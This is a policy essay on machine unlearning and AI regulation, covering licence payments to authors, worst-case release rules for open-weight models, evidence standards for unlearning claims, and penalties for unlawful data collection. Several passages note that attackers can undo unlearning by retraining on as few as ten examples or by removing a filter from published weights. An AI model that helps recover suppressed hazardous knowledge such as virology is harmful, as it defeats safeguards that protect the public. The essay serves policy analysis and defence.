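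Dividing the money would be difficult. If a scheme shared $100 million in proportion to the number of tokens each work contributed, a novel of 100,000 tokens in a training set of 15 trillion would earn its author 67 cents. By comparison, the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement came to about $3,000 per book. A fairer formula would give books more weight than web pages, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and large publishers would lobby over them.

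A compulsory licence takes away the author's right to say no. Some novelists object to any use of their books in AI, at any price, and a voluntary licence would let them refuse. Payment is close to an insult when the data is a private phone number, since a woman hiding from a stalker doesn't want to sell hers.

### Release decisions that assume the worst

If suppression may fail, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can simply count the suppressed ability as present. Tse and colleagues recommend nearly this in their framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026. They would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it through further training, and not by how it behaves on release day. They would then weigh that ability against who might use it, in what setting, and how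 well society could withstand the harm. The result places the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the developer publishes the weights, because even maliciously modified versions would pose an acceptable risk.
- Yellow: the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and other users then got access through the company's servers. The company released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

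This rule is the right starting point for virology knowledge because it doesn't depend on premises 3 or 4. It treats a model as dangerous until the developer shows that a determined attacker fails to undo the unlearning. However, a serious simulated attack, like the one OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, can cost more than most small developers can afford, and some useful models would stay closed.

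The framework leaves the boundaries between zones to "holistic judgment", and Z.AI, which helped write it, would apply it to its own products. Staging has limits too. Partners who test a model with its safeguards on learn little about what it can do without them, so at least some partners need permission to retrain it. The stages are useful only if the developer is prepared to stop before the last one, which nobody can reverse.

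### Evidence for a claim of unlearning

A law could leave unlearning optional but regulate what companies say about it. Anyone who claimed to have unlearned something would have to state:

- which item, and which version of the model
- whether the claim is removal or suppression
- which recovery methods testers tried, with what access and budget
- what the unlearned model was compared with
- how many attempts succeeded, out of all attempts.

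*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) used roughly this approach to test whether an assistant disclosed deleted records in its answers. The researchers screened the answers with text-matching software, a language model and human reviewers, without telling the model or the reviewers which condition each answer came from. They counted every outcome, including the awkward ones.

In the limited-memory audit, the weights returned deleted facts in 0.11% of tests, but the complete system returned them in up to 13.6%. A developer could truthfully advertise only the lower figure, so a standard should require a test of the system that people actually use. For open weights, it should also require a test after further training, since Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers undid leading unlearning methods by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues advise developers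 to retest a model after any material change. A claim of unlearning should also lapse after such a change, because harmless training can bring knowledge back.

Bogen and colleagues add that a test has to fit the law in question. A low score on a virology quiz is no evidence about copyright. Enforcement could come from existing consumer law, since a false claim to have unlearned data would resemble Everalbum's alleged failure to delete photographs as promised. Any list of attacks goes out of date, so the standard would expose careless claims much more reliably than it would confirm careful ones.

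### Three items under the seven rules

| Rule | Scraped phone number | Novel | Virology knowledge in open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before training | Filter numbers by format | Leave out the book files, though quotations remain | Filter the papers, at some cost to medicine |
| Output test | Good fit for a hosted chatbot | Good fit for word-for-word passages | Fails once a user removes the filter |
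| Model built for deletion | Works only if the number is in a separate store | Works if the book has its own module | Leave the module out, though tests so far are small |
| Deletion at the next full run | Good fit, with a filter until then | Good fit, if the old model retires | Too late for published copies |
| Payment | Poor fit | Good fit, unless the author objects to any use | Doesn't reduce the danger |
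| Worst-case release decision | Assume that users can extract it | Assume that users can extract it | Best fit |
| Evidence standard | Compare its probability with similar numbers | Measure how much text comes out | State the attacker's budget |

For the phone number and the novel, adding a filter now and deleting the material from the training data before the next full training run would achieve most of what a removal order aims at. The novelist could also be paid. Decisions about virology knowledge need to come before training and before release, because every later measure depends on someone still controlling the model.

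### Whether accepting suppression rewards unlawful collection

A law that accepts suppression can make breaking the law cheaper than obeying it. Suppose two companies build similar chatbots. One spends $20 million on licences and careful filtering. The other illegally scrapes whatever it can find and later satisfies the regulator with a $1 million output filter, spending $19 million less.

The European Law Institute's draft offers a partial answer. In deciding how much effort is proportionate, a regulator would consider whether the developer complied with data protection and other law when it built the model. A developer that broke the law might have to retrain its model in a case where a compliant one would only need to add a filter. But the factors also include "the amount of investment made", which favors the developers that spent the most, even if the money went into a model built on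 unlawful data. Legislators who adopt the draft should remove that factor or apply it only to developers that complied.

A better answer is to separate protecting the victim from penalising the company. A woman whose number appears in a chatbot's answers needs it to stop appearing, and a filter can do that within days. A regulator can accept the filter for that purpose and still take away the company's gain through a fine or, in serious cases, model destruction. If regulators catch one offender in four, the fine in this example would have to exceed $76 million (19 / 0.25) to make breaking the law unprofitable on average.

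The result then depends on whether regulators impose such penalties, and in Europe they have hardly begun. A court overturned Italy's fine against OpenAI. Until regulators regularly impose penalties that courts uphold, the critics are right that a duty to suppress, on its own, leaves unlawful collection profitable.
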